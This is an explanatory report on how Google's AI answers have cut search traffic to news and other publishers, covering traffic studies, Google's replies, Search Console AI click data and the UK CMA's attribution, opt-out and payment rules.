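Rijo (2026) reports in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* that search engines supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier. Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, warned that a lower share does not necessarily mean fewer visits from search, since the share would also fall if readers arrived more often by other routes. But Rijo reports that overall traffic held up. If total page views stayed the same, the fall from 21% to 12% means about 43% fewer page views from search, which is close to the fall that Chartbeat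 measured directly.

#### How much of the fall is due to AI answers

TechCentral.ie's *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026) said it was uncertain exactly how much of the decline AI answers had caused. The experiment suggests AI Overviews probably don't account for all of it. A 40% loss of clicks per search would have cut total clicks by 40% only if Google had gone from showing no AI Overviews to showing one on every search. But Google was already showing many in July 2025 and still doesn't show them on every search.

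Other possible causes include AI Mode, chatbots, changes to Google's ranking and weaker interest in news. AI Overviews may also reduce visits to news publishers more than visits to the mix of sites in the experiment.

The share of Google searches that end without a click to any website was already rising before AI Overviews existed. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026) reports that it was 49% in 2019, 60.45% in 2024 and 68.01% in the first four months of 2026. The share rose by about two percentage points a year up to 2024 and by nearly four a year afterwards, so AI Overviews may have sped up the trend.

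The same caution applies to Business Insider, a US news site that cut 21% of its staff after losing search traffic. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, the site's visits from ordinary search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google launched AI Overviews two-thirds of the way through that period.

The choice of starting date also affects the size of the loss. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* that visits from Google Search were down by 21% since May 2023, but by a third since November 2024. Search traffic must have risen between those two dates, so part of the later fall undid an earlier gain. The US presidential election can't explain much of the fall, though it may have raised traffic to news sites in November 2024. *Small publishers hit hardest by search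 traffic declines* (Axios, 2026) reported that Chartbeat also found a 34% drop from December to December.

Search engines supplied 19% of the traffic to 565 US and UK news publishers in July 2025, little changed since early 2019, according to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn't traditional Search*. That figure includes Discover, Google's article feed, which had become the largest source of Google visits to these publishers. Growth in Discover could have hidden a fall in visits from ordinary search.

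Some readers who stopped coming from search still reach publishers in other ways. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape*, which covers more than 4,000 sites in 70 countries, says that overall traffic has held steady despite a 34% fall in search traffic. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reported growth in visits from people who went straight to a publisher's site, moved between its pages or followed links that software can't trace, such as those in private messages. Chatbots have replaced very little of the lost search traffic. Axios reported that visits from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year, but that chatbots still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views.

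### Google's reply

Google denies that AI answers have caused a large overall loss of clicks to websites. Its most detailed reply is *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), published in August 2025. Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, wrote that total clicks from ordinary results to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She also said that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back to Google. Reid argued that people were searching more and seeing more links, which gave websites more chances to attract visitors. She dismissed outside reports of dramatic losses as inaccurate and said they often relied on flawed methods or isolated examples.

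Reid gave no click totals. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* objected that Google didn't disclose how many searches led to clicks, and The Decoder noted that Google hadn't released detailed traffic figures for its AI features. As of 2 December 2026, Google had still released very little data on how AI had affected its search business, according to *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?* (Silverio, 2026).

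Publishers could still be losing readers even if Reid is right about total clicks. If Google sent a million more clicks to forums and a million fewer to newspapers, the total wouldn't change. Reid acknowledged that traffic was moving between sites, with forums, videos and podcasts among those attracting more interest.

#### Do people search more?

Extra searches could in principle make up for fewer clicks per search, as Google argues. In the experiment, people made 0.52 clicks to outside websites per search with AI Overviews and 0.64 without, so they would have had to search about 23% more for websites to get the same number of clicks. Agarwal and Sen found no measurable difference in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise and doesn't quite rule out an increase of that size.

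Total clicks per person is a more informative measure because it includes the effect of any extra searching. Over two weeks, people who saw AI Overviews made about 16 clicks to outside sites from the searches that produced one, while people whose AI Overviews had been removed made between 23 and 24 from the same kinds of search. The experiment was too short to show whether AI Overviews gradually lead people to use Google more, but it gave no sign that extra searches were making up for the lost clicks.

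#### Are the remaining clicks better?

If AI Overviews mostly prevented pointless visits, the extra clicks in the group without them should have been lower quality. Agarwal and Sen tested this in their June revision. According to Search Engine Journal, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same browser tab led back to the results page in both groups, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any activity. The groups also spent similar amounts of time on the sites they visited.

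Agarwal and Sen concluded that this was "at odds with the view that AIOs primarily eliminate low-engagement website visits". Google may have better data, because it can see far more clicks than any outside researcher, but it has not published the figures behind its claim.

Reid also wrote that people were happier with the new search experience. In the experiment, people who lost AI Overviews rated the quality of information on Google and the ease of finding it about the same as the control group did. More than 95% of people in each group noticed no change or weren't sure.

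### How many more clicks the links would need

At the rates Pew reported, 1,000 searches without an AI Overview would produce about 150 clicks on ordinary results. With an AI Overview, they would produce about 80 clicks on ordinary results and 10 on source links. To match the total without an Overview, source links would have to attract about 70 clicks instead of 10.

The 2026 experiment allows a similar calculation. In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Agarwal and Sen wrote that source links in AI Overviews generated about 8% of all clicks. In the table, this is interpreted as 8% of the outside clicks on searches with an AI Overview.

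| Per 1,000 searches | Pew, March 2025 | Agarwal and Sen, January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks without an AI Overview | 150 | 610 |
| Ordinary clicks with an AI Overview | 80 | about 350 |
| Source-link clicks | 10 | about 30 |
| Total clicks with an AI Overview | 90 | 380 |
| Shortfall | 60 | 230 |
| Source-link clicks needed to break even | 70 | about 260 |
| Increase needed | 7 times as many | 8 to 9 times as many |

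Agarwal and Sen's totals are much higher than Pew's, partly because they counted every click from a search to an outside site, while Pew recorded only the next page each person visited. Their participants were also fairly active internet users. The columns are therefore more useful for comparing the size of the increase needed than the number of clicks.

Agarwal and Sen don't specify which clicks they count in "all clicks". If they meant the control group's outside clicks from every search, including searches without an AI Overview, source links got nearly 100 clicks per 1,000 searches with an AI Overview and would need about 330, or between three and four times as many. The shortfall is 230 clicks on either reading.

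Both calculations assume that people would make the same number of searches with or without AI Overviews. They also assume that extra clicks on source links wouldn't replace clicks on ordinary results. If some readers clicked a source link instead of the same page's ordinary link, clicks on source links would have to rise even more. The Pew column has another weakness because it compares different searches. It assumes that those with an AI Overview would otherwise have led to clicks as often as those without one.

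Some clicks are also worth more than others. A publisher might gain more from one new subscriber than from ten people who glance at a page and leave. But the experiment found no difference in how people behaved after clicking, so there is no good reason yet to count each remaining click as worth more than a lost one.

Even a redesign that doubled clicks on source links would fall well short of these targets. It would recover 10 of the 60 missing clicks in Pew's data and about 30 of the 230 in the experiment.

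### What better links could achieve

Google said that inline links in AI Overviews increased traffic to publishers' websites in early tests in 2024. This is plausible, but Google didn't publish the size of the increase. Even if inline links bring publishers more visitors than older AI Overviews did, they could still bring fewer than a results page with no AI Overview.

Google has also said that people click through to a site twice as often once they have chosen it as a Preferred Source. The "Preferred" label may not account for all of that increase, because people choose sites they already like and the feature is meant to show them those sites more often. A site could get more clicks even if its click-through rate stayed the same.

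Publishers can't tell from either claim how many clicks a hover preview or an inline link adds in an AI answer today. Google could measure this by showing different designs to randomly chosen users and comparing the clicks. It presumably runs many tests of this kind, but it hasn't published results that would answer the question.

Chapekis and colleagues note that, in older designs, a phone might show no sources until the user tapped "Show more". Bringing those hidden links into view should help. However, even on desktop pages where AI Overviews highlighted up to three sources, many people may have had no reason to click because they already had their answer.

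Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe studies which found that publishers lost traffic when Google News shut down in Spain and when Google removed Associated Press stories from the service. Google News mostly helped people find articles, so its links sent publishers readers they might not otherwise have had. An AI Overview also links to articles, but it can answer people's questions before they click.

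Links should therefore work best when the reader still wants something the answer didn't provide. The gardener who still wants to see where to cut would have a clearer reason to visit the magazine if the answer included an inline link to "photographs of pruning cuts" rather than only the magazine's name.

#### The position of the answer

Page layout may matter more than link design. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews at the top of the page reduced clicks to outside sites from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. When they appeared lower down, the rates with and without them were almost identical, at 0.68 and 0.69. More than 80% of the Overviews appeared at the top.

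This doesn't prove that moving AI Overviews down would restore the lost clicks, because Google chose where to put them and may have placed them lower on searches where people were likely to click a result anyway. If position explains the difference, though, moving them below the first few results would help publishers far more than doubling the clicks on source links.

Agarwal and Sen recommend making source links "substantially more prominent" and trying designs that keep a real way for readers to reach the original content. They argue that a remedy should depend on whether people are likely to use the links, not just on whether the links exist. The UK rule doesn't go that far, because Google can meet its duty to credit sources even if few people click.

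### Would more links just divide the same clicks?

Google told the CMA that publishers might get fewer clicks if it had to show dozens of links. Reid had argued in 2025 that more links meant more opportunities for websites. Both could be true if a few extra links help readers find a suitable page but a very long list puts them off. No published study shows how many links it takes before adding more stops helping.

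Suppose AI Overviews get 10 source-link clicks per 1,000 searches. With three links, each gets about 3.3 clicks on average. If Google shows eight links and the total stays the same, each averages only 1.25. The eight links would need about 27 clicks in total to leave the original three publishers no worse off. Publishers as a group would then gain 17 clicks, still far fewer than the 60 missing in Pew's case.

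Dividing clicks among more links hurts a publisher that already had a link, but it may help one that had none. A small gardening magazine, for example, is better off with 1.25 clicks than with zero. Publishers as a group lose only if the extra links reduce total clicks.

The argument also applies only to adding links, not to making existing ones easier to see. A shortage of links probably wasn't the main problem, since 88% of the AI Overviews in Pew's study already cited at least three sources.

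### Traffic since the links changed

The available figures from after May 2026 show no recovery. The 40% fall that Chartbeat measured runs to July, two months after Google announced more inline links and hover previews. In Chartbeat's figures for July to September, the share of North American publishers' page views that came from search fell to 12%.

Reports from individual publishers were no more encouraging. In late July, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* that Google had "basically stopped sending people to websites", including Axios's own. Chartbeat's data shows that this is an exaggeration for publishers in general. In November, Southern (2026) reported another large fall, at the US digital publisher Ziff Davis, in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*.

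Any benefit from the new links was too small to reverse the decline, but these figures don't prove that the links failed. Google was expanding its AI features at the same time, so publishers might have lost even more readers with the old design. The yearly comparisons also include many months before the links changed.

Google's larger set of link changes came on 15 October, too late to affect Chartbeat's figures for July to September. The UK duty to credit sources had been in force for only two days by 5 December, too short a time to measure a meaningful effect on traffic.

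The effect of the duty will be hard to isolate even when those figures arrive. Researchers could compare clicks from UK users with clicks from users elsewhere, but that would work only if Google showed UK users different links. If Google uses the same designs everywhere, the best evidence would come from an experiment in which it randomly varied the links and published the number of clicks per search.

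## Can publishers measure the readers they get from AI answers?

Since 1 December 2026, Google has shown publishers how many clicks they get from its AI answers. The figure combines AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google's guide for site owners describes no way to tell these visitors apart from other Google visitors once they arrive. The figure also leaves out people who read an AI answer without visiting the site, which is the loss publishers complain about most.

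### One total for all of Search

Before June 2026, a publisher couldn't measure how its source links performed in AI answers because Search Console included their clicks and impressions in the site's general search totals. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* (2025) reported that Google had begun to count AI Mode in those totals but would not let site owners separate it out. According to askstudies' *Google AI Mode traffic data comes to Search Console* (2025), a follow-up question in AI Mode counted as a new query, so one long conversation could give a site several impressions.

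Suppose Search Console showed the gardening magazine 20,000 impressions and 600 clicks, a click-through rate of 3%. (All the magazine's figures in this section are invented.) Half the impressions came from AI answers. The magazine couldn't tell from the totals whether those answers brought 100 of the clicks, which would mean hardly anyone was clicking the source links, or 300, which would mean the links worked as well as the ordinary results.

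Search Console also reports a site's average position in the results. *Google's 'Generative AI' Search Console Data Is A Trap For Marketers* (Taylor, 2026) argues that Google distorted this number by assigning position one to every link in an AI Overview. A site could seem to climb the rankings just because it appeared in more AI Overviews, even while losing visitors.

### Impressions but no clicks

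On 3 June, Google launched a separate report for AI answers but kept including them in the overall totals. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), site owners could see impressions by page, country, device and date. A second report covered AI features in Discover.

The country breakdown is based on where each search took place, so a publisher can pick out the UK searches that the UK rule covers. According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, if an AI answer links to two pages from the same site, the site's total rises by one impression. The table of pages counts each page separately, so its figures can add up to more than the site's total.

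Google first offered its generative AI performance report to a subset of website owners in the UK. In August, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026) found the report in all of the roughly 25 accounts it checked, but Google's John Mueller said that not every site had it yet. By the end of the month, Google was extending it worldwide, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*. Sites with too few impressions in AI answers don't get a report, which could exclude some small publishers.

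The magazine could see from these reports that Google was showing its links more often, but not whether anyone clicked them. For six months, publishers therefore had no official count of clicks on the redesigned links.

### What Google added in December

Loew announced the click data on 1 December, and Google began rolling it out to sites worldwide the same day. Schwartz (2026) quotes the definitions in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. A click means that a user clicked through to the site from an AI feature in Search, and an impression means that such a feature showed a user a link to the site.

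The reports evidently include clicks from before the launch, because on launch day *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) compared click-through rates for two periods. Publishers have to read the figures in Search Console or export them by hand, since Google hasn't yet made them available to other software through its Search Console API.

Google also announced query groups, which collect similar searches under a topic. It won't show individual searches, because many are unique and could compromise someone's privacy. The magazine might see a group about pruning fruit trees, but not the exact question from the gardener in Leeds. For each group, Google gives an impression share, the proportion of AI answers that included a link to the site. If Google showed 200 AI answers about pruning fruit trees and 30 linked to the magazine, the magazine's share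 would be 15%.

Google said that 50% of sites with daily impressions in its AI features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall, which means the other half had the same rate or a lower one. The figure weights every site equally, so it doesn't show how publishers fared or how many clicks the sites received.

The first outside analyses of the data differ. Wilson-Beales, a publishing consultant, found that AI features brought a noticeable minority of search clicks on a typical site, usually at a click-through rate below the site's overall rate. Between the two periods, AI impressions rose on every site, while the click-through rate fell on most. Sanchez (2026), in *Search Console AI Clicks*, reported that AI answers did better than ordinary search on most of a marketing agency's small-business client sites.

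Neither sample represents the web, and both findings could be right. Someone looking for a roofer still has to contact one after reading the answer, but a factual question may not require a visit to any site. Small businesses may also rank low in ordinary results, which would make their usual click-through rate easy to exceed.

Even a high rate doesn't prove that people are clicking source links. Wilson-Beales points out that an AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box, and that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the report counts clicks on the box's headlines. The report also doesn't break down clicks by type of link, so the magazine can't tell whether a reader used an inline link or a source card.

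### How the data measures up to the rule

Paragraph 7 of the UK rule requires Google to give publishers "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement" with their content in AI answers. The CMA's Interpretative Notes explain what those metrics should include.

| What the CMA expects | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | No | Yes |
| Click-through rate | No | Yes |
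| A way to identify visits from AI answers | No | Google's guide describes none |
| AI figures separate from ordinary results | Yes | Yes |
| Access through a common tool such as Search Console | Yes | Yes |

Google has gone further than the notes by using query groups to give publishers some information about the searches that led to their content. News publishers' trade bodies had asked for this information, but the CMA did not add it to the notes.

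Google's definition of an impression may be too narrow, however. Under the notes, Google should provide data on when its AI answers display a publisher's content, including where Google attributes it. But Google counts an impression only when it displays a link. If it bases an answer on the magazine's page but links to a garden centre, the magazine's report won't include an impression for that answer. It is unclear from the notes whether Google should count such cases.

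#### Labels for visits from AI answers

The CMA wants publishers to be able to identify clicks from AI answers so that they can judge the quality of those visits. When a reader arrives from Google, the publisher's own software can record how long they stay and whether they subscribe. But it can't compare AI visits with ordinary ones if both look like visits from Google. A label, such as a short code in the link's address, would let the software tell them apart.

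Some respondents to the consultation wanted Google to supply measures of quality, such as how deeply visitors engaged with a site. Google replied that most publishers could already assess quality with Search Console and their own software, and that it would be unfair to demand new measures from Google alone. The CMA did not think the existing information was enough. It chose labels over quality scores from Google because publishers would trust their own assessments more, and because labels would burden Google less.

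Google doesn't appear to have announced such a label. Its guide says site owners can identify traffic from Google Search in their own software or server logs, but doesn't mention separating out visits from AI answers. If Google hasn't provided a label some other way, this is the clearest gap between the notes and what publishers have, and Google would have to show the CMA that it satisfies paragraph 7 without a label.

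### Why AI Overviews and AI Mode share one figure

When respondents to the consultation asked for data, they most often requested separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The BBC, the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group, Skyscanner and Trainline were among those asking. Respondents argued that people use the two features differently and that each sends a different number of visitors to other sites. With separate figures, publishers could adapt their content and commercial plans to each feature.

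Google answered that the two features increasingly work as one, so assigning each click to one of them would misrepresent what users did. It also said that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time, and that combined figures would be steadier for publishers. The CMA removed Google's explanation of the volatility from the published decision, so outsiders can't assess it.

The CMA sided with Google because it expected combined data to be enough for publishers to decide whether to use the opt-out control. Its August summary describes the metrics as "aggregated across features". That reasoning is sound for the opt-out decision, because the control covers both features, so the magazine couldn't opt out of just one.

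Combined data is much less useful for judging links. Suppose the magazine gets 9,000 impressions in AI Overviews at a click-through rate of 2%, and 1,000 in AI Mode at 1%. Its combined rate is 190 / 10,000, or 1.9%. Google then makes its links clearer, and the rates rise to 2.2% and 1.2%. But many readers have also switched to AI Mode, so the magazine now gets 5,000 impressions in each feature. Its combined rate falls to 170 / 10,000, or 1.7%, even though the rate rose in both features.

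Google's point about volatility has some merit for small sites. If a site had 200 impressions in AI Mode, two extra clicks would raise its click-through rate by one percentage point. But Google could show separate figures only to sites with enough impressions, and it already withholds the whole report from sites with too few.

### What a visit is worth

The table shows one month at the magazine, assuming that its software can recognise visits from AI answers.

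| | AI answers | Ordinary results | All of Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Clicks | 300 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Click-through rate | 1.5% | 5% | 3.8% |
| Income from those visits | £24 | £100 | £124 |
| Income per visit | 8p | 5p | 5.4p |
| Income per 1,000 impressions | £1.20 | £2.50 | £2.07 |

Search Console supplies the impressions and clicks for AI answers and for all of Search. The magazine subtracts the AI figures from the totals to estimate the impressions and clicks from ordinary results. The estimate is rough because Search Console can count two links to the same site as a single impression.

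Each visit from an AI answer earns the magazine more than a visit from ordinary results, which would fit Google's claim that AI answers send better clicks. But so few people click that 1,000 impressions in AI answers earn less than half as much as 1,000 in ordinary results. The magazine needs to know its earnings per visit and per impression to judge what the links are worth.

The magazine should also be careful with small samples. If £15 of the £24 came from one new subscriber, the rest of the income averages only 3p per visit. That one subscriber would have made AI visits look more valuable than ordinary ones, so the magazine would need several months of data before relying on the difference.

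Without labels, the magazine could still calculate all the click-through rates. But it would know only that its visits from Google earned 5.4p on average, and couldn't test whether clicks from AI answers were better.

### The visits that never happened

At the ordinary click rate of 5%, the magazine's 20,000 impressions in AI answers would have brought 1,000 clicks instead of 300. The magazine may have lost fewer than 700 visits to AI answers, though. Without them, it might have ranked too low to appear in some of those searches, and people who wanted a quick fact might have got it from a snippet.

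The actual loss could also be larger, because some of it appears in the figures for ordinary results. When someone reads an AI Overview and ignores the magazine's ordinary link below it, Search Console can record an ordinary impression without a click. None of the new reports shows how often an AI Overview appeared above that link. The magazine's click-through rate in AI answers could therefore rise while its total visits from Google fell.

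Guardian Media Group and the European Publishers Council asked for measures comparing how AI features and traditional search affect traffic, but the CMA didn't include them in its notes. To produce such a measure, Google would have to compare similar searches with and without an AI answer, rather than just count clicks more carefully. Outside researchers have made such comparisons on a small scale.

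For the same reason, the magazine can't tell from the 300 clicks how many visits it would lose by opting out. Wilson-Beales calls AI clicks traffic "exposed" to that decision, because some of those readers might still arrive through ordinary results.

### How the CMA may judge the links

The CMA has said it may judge attribution by the number and frequency of links in AI answers, or by qualitative evidence of users' trust. It has set no target for either.

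The CMA would need to know how many answers have links as well as the average number of links per answer. If Google put eight links in half its answers and none in the rest, the average would be four, the same as if every answer had four, but half the answers would give readers nothing to check. The CMA would also have to check a sample of answers against their sources to find out whether the links are accurate.

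Evidence about whether people trust AI answers could fill part of that gap. Interviews might show whether people notice the sources and understand which statement each one supports. But people may trust an answer because it has links, without opening any, so greater trust would be a good sign only if the answers deserved it. The CMA could test this by showing people answers with correct and incorrect source credits and asking them to check which sources support the text.

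The CMA could also ask Google for click-through rates for inline links, source cards and other designs. It could then compare the designs, which publishers can't do with Search Console.

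## What can publishers do if the links do not bring enough readers?

Publishers can withdraw from Google's AI answers, negotiate with Google for payment, or press regulators for stronger rules. None of these has clearly worked yet. A publisher that withdraws alone may lose clicks while the AI answer still appears, and Google chooses which publishers to pay. The CMA has not ordered Google to pay publishers, and it has refused to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI.

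### How the opt-out works

Google includes sites in AI answers by default, according to *Search generative AI control*, its help page for site owners, so owners who want to leave have to opt out. They can opt out part of a site by registering a folder separately in Search Console and giving it its own setting. A newspaper could keep its recipes out of AI answers and leave its news in. The change usually takes a day or two, although some pages stay longer because Google stores copies of them.

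A site that opts out no longer appears in AI answers or Discover's AI features, but it keeps its place in ordinary search results. Google may still use the site's pages to help its systems process the language of queries and websites.

The control doesn't stop Google from training its models on a site; owners need a separate setting, Google-Extended, for that. The UK rule also gives publishers control over fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, but Google doesn't have to remove anything its models have already learned. In Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*, Jason Kint, who runs the trade body Digital Content Next, objected that the remedy deals only with future use and ignores the content Google has already taken.

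The control took effect on 17 June, at first only for UK sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026). *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google made it available worldwide on 31 August. Search Engine Journal gives that date for the AI performance report instead. Google probably released both at about the same time, since site owners in the US have said they can see the control. But outside the UK, Google offers it by choice and could withdraw it.

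### The ban on retaliation

Under the UK rule, Google must not try to stop publishers from using the opt-out control or penalise them for using it. PPC Land reports that the ban on penalties covers ranking a site lower or otherwise disadvantaging it in ordinary search results. The CMA added a provision after its consultation because publishers might fear that Google would punish them in other countries for opting out in Britain.

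Google also can't get round an opt-out by paying someone else to crawl the site. It can still use open-source datasets that contain the site's pages. The Financial Times, DMG Media and Guardian Media Group all opposed this, but the CMA replied that anyone can use those datasets.

A publisher would find it hard to prove that Google had retaliated against it for opting out. Google changes its rankings often, so if a site slipped a month later, its publisher couldn't easily tell a penalty from a routine update. The CMA could investigate using evidence from inside Google that publishers can't see.

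The ban on downranking also applies only outside AI features, and Google decides what goes inside them. In July, *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google was putting Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews. A newspaper that opts out may lose its place in those carousels, and Google could argue that this is how the control works. Losing that place might hurt a news site more than losing the source links.

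### Leaving alone and leaving together

Google warns on its help page that other sites' content will remain in AI answers and "may appear similar to yours". The gardening magazine shows why this matters. (The numbers are invented.)

Suppose people make 10,000 searches a month about pruning plum trees. Without AI Overviews, the magazine's ordinary link would get 350 clicks. With an AI Overview on every search, the ordinary link would get 200 and the source link 60.

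If the magazine opts out, Google writes much the same answer using pages from a fruit grower and a garden centre. The magazine loses its 60 clicks from source links, though perhaps 15 of those readers find its ordinary link instead.

| Each month | Ordinary link | Source link | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI Overviews | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| The magazine stays in | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| The magazine leaves alone | 215 | 0 | 215 |
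| Many sites leave, and 6,000 searches no longer show an AI Overview | 296 | 0 | 296 |

If only the magazine leaves, it loses 45 clicks and gains nothing. It does better in the last row because Google has too few good pages left to produce an AI Overview for most of the searches. The magazine gets 210 clicks from the 6,000 searches without an AI Overview and 86 from the other 4,000. In this example, leaving brings the magazine more clicks once the exits remove the AI Overview from more than a third of searches.

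It would be difficult to get enough sites to leave. Each would prefer the others to leave first, because a garden centre that stays could get almost all of the answer's links. The CMA opened the control to publishers from every country partly so that traffic wouldn't go to rivals that had no way to leave, but it can't do anything about rivals that choose to stay. Even if many sites left, there may always be enough pages to answer a question as common as when to prune a plum tree. Their leaving would have more effect on subjects that only a few publishers cover.

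### Who has opted out?

Nobody has published a count, but the CMA should get one in Google's first compliance report in early January.

Publishers' comments suggest that few use the option to stop Google from drawing on their pages when it writes answers. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, told Digiday in June that the option was "nonsensical" and doubted anyone would use it. His criticism was partly mistaken, because he wanted a way to stop Google from using publishers' pages in its answers, and the option does that.

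Abu-Fadel reports that Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, said in November that "everyone is holding off" because publishers didn't know how many clicks they would lose. The Economist hadn't tested the control either. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are".

Google has since supplied the missing figures in Britain and elsewhere, as Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) noted. Dicker had expected the data just before Black Friday, when publishers may not want to risk their visibility on Google. The data came four days after Black Friday, but Christmas shopping still gives some publishers a reason to wait until the new year.

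One site has already tried leaving Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reported that the site used its exit to estimate the share of clicks these features had been sending it. Clicks on its regular listings may also have risen. If so, the site lost less than 21% overall, because some readers reached it through those listings instead. That is encouraging for publishers thinking of leaving, but a newspaper or a recipe site could get a very different result.

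Larger publishers could run a similar test on one folder and compare it with the rest of the site. Phil Andraos of Reuters said in June that the agency would probably do some testing. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishers at a Press Gazette conference that month were told it would be a "travesty" if none of them opted out. Digiday thought niche outlets and those with many subscribers were most likely to experiment, since publishers that depend on advertising can't risk losing much traffic.

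Stuart Forrest, who used to run audience development at Bauer Media, expects hardly anyone to opt out and fears Google will use this as proof that publishers are happy. A low number of opt-outs in January would be weak evidence of that, because publishers had click data for only the last three days of the period the report covers.

### Does the right to leave help publishers bargain?

The CMA says publishers gain bargaining power if they can refuse to let Google use their pages in AI answers. Google needs good pages to write good answers, so it would have a reason to offer publishers more visitors, better credit or money. The CMA insisted on controls for folders and single pages partly because many publishers couldn't afford to withdraw a whole site, so threatening to do so would give them no leverage.

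The argument holds only if losing the content would hurt Google more than losing the clicks would hurt the publisher. The gardening magazine has almost no leverage, because by leaving it would lose 45 clicks while Google would lose only one of many pages about plum trees. A publisher with reviews or data that nobody else has is in a much stronger position, and so is a group that can withdraw hundreds of titles at once.

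Some respondents to the consultation, including the press regulator Impress, doubted that publishers would feel able to leave, given how prominent AI Overviews are. The CMA acknowledged the concern but still expected the rule to reduce the imbalance.

Clearer links may also weaken publishers' case for payment. Abu-Fadel reports that David Buttle, founder of SPUR, a publishers' coalition on AI standards, believes Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic to keep them in its AI products without offering them anything else. If so, Google's link changes in October were partly a bargaining move. Publishers might accept traffic alone if the links brought enough readers, but traffic from Google was still falling in the latest figures.

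### The deals Google offers

Google already pays some publishers for AI-related uses of their work. Press Gazette reports that Der Spiegel, El País and The Guardian are among those in a pilot programme. Unlike OpenAI's and Microsoft's agreements with publishers, Google's don't mention licensing. They build on its existing partnerships, mainly News Showcase, a scheme from 2020 that has paid news publishers at least $1 billion. Google says it is paying for "extended display rights" and for ways of delivering the content.

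The terms may be broader than that description suggests. In June, PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) relayed a report by the technology news site The Information, based on one unnamed source. The source said Google wanted wide rights over participants' content, possibly including the right to train its models on it. Publishers that refused to join would eventually lose the yearly fee they get for appearing in Google News, because Google planned to end that scheme. Google replied that it was working with a wide range of publishers to explore how AI could "drive more engaged audiences".

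It is less clear whether the deals prevent publishers from opting out. Tobitt's July article, citing the New York Post, said Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot if they opted out of AI Overviews. If so, publishers can still opt out, but they have to give up the money. The article's subheading made the stronger claim that the deals do prevent opting out. The contracts don't appear to be public, so the weaker claim is safer.

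Paying a publisher on the condition that it stays in AI Overviews isn't obviously illegal. The CMA's Interpretative Notes allow Google and a publisher to agree on how the publisher uses the control, and a newspaper that accepts a fee to stay in has made a commercial choice. But the rule forbids Google to penalise publishers for opting out. Cutting off an existing payment because a newspaper had left AI Overviews would look much more like a penalty than declining to sign a new deal. The rule's example of a penalty concerns search rankings, and the CMA doesn't seem to have said publicly how the ban applies to money.

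The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* describes another pilot, in which Google pays publishers according to how much their content contributes to AI answers in search and other products. The report cites people familiar with the tests.

This seems to conflict with Google's statement to the CMA that it couldn't easily tell which pages had made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Both could be true, because Google could estimate a publisher's contribution across millions of answers well enough to calculate a payment and still be unsure which of ten similar pages deserves the link in one of them. But if Google can measure contributions for a hundred publishers, the CMA has good reason to ask whether it could do the same for others.

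### Could a regulator order Google to pay?

DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. Two other respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, argued that an opt-out wouldn't work and that Britain should make licensing mandatory. They pointed to the EU, where a copyright directive lets publishers refuse the use of their content or demand a fee. In their view, Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined that right.

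Google has responded to demands for payment by pointing to its voluntary deals. It says it has formed commercial partnerships with more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers over the past few years.

The CMA has promised further measures "if needed" to secure a fair exchange of value, but it has set no date for them and no test for when they would be needed. It plans to watch, among other things, whether publishers sign deals with Google, but more deals could mean either that publishers had gained bargaining power or that they had accepted poor terms for fear of losing the fees they already had.

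If Google paid publishers each time it used their work in an AI answer, a gardening magazine would earn a little even when a gardener read the answer about plum trees and didn't click the link.

### Separate crawlers for search and AI

Because Googlebot serves both search and AI, many respondents wanted the CMA to make Google use two crawlers, so that a publisher could allow one and block the other. The BBC, DMG Media, Guardian Media Group, the European Publishers Council and the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare considered this more effective than a setting run by Google. They said that two crawlers would let publishers see how often Google collected their pages and for which purpose, and that a setting would leave them less confident that Google was respecting their wishes.

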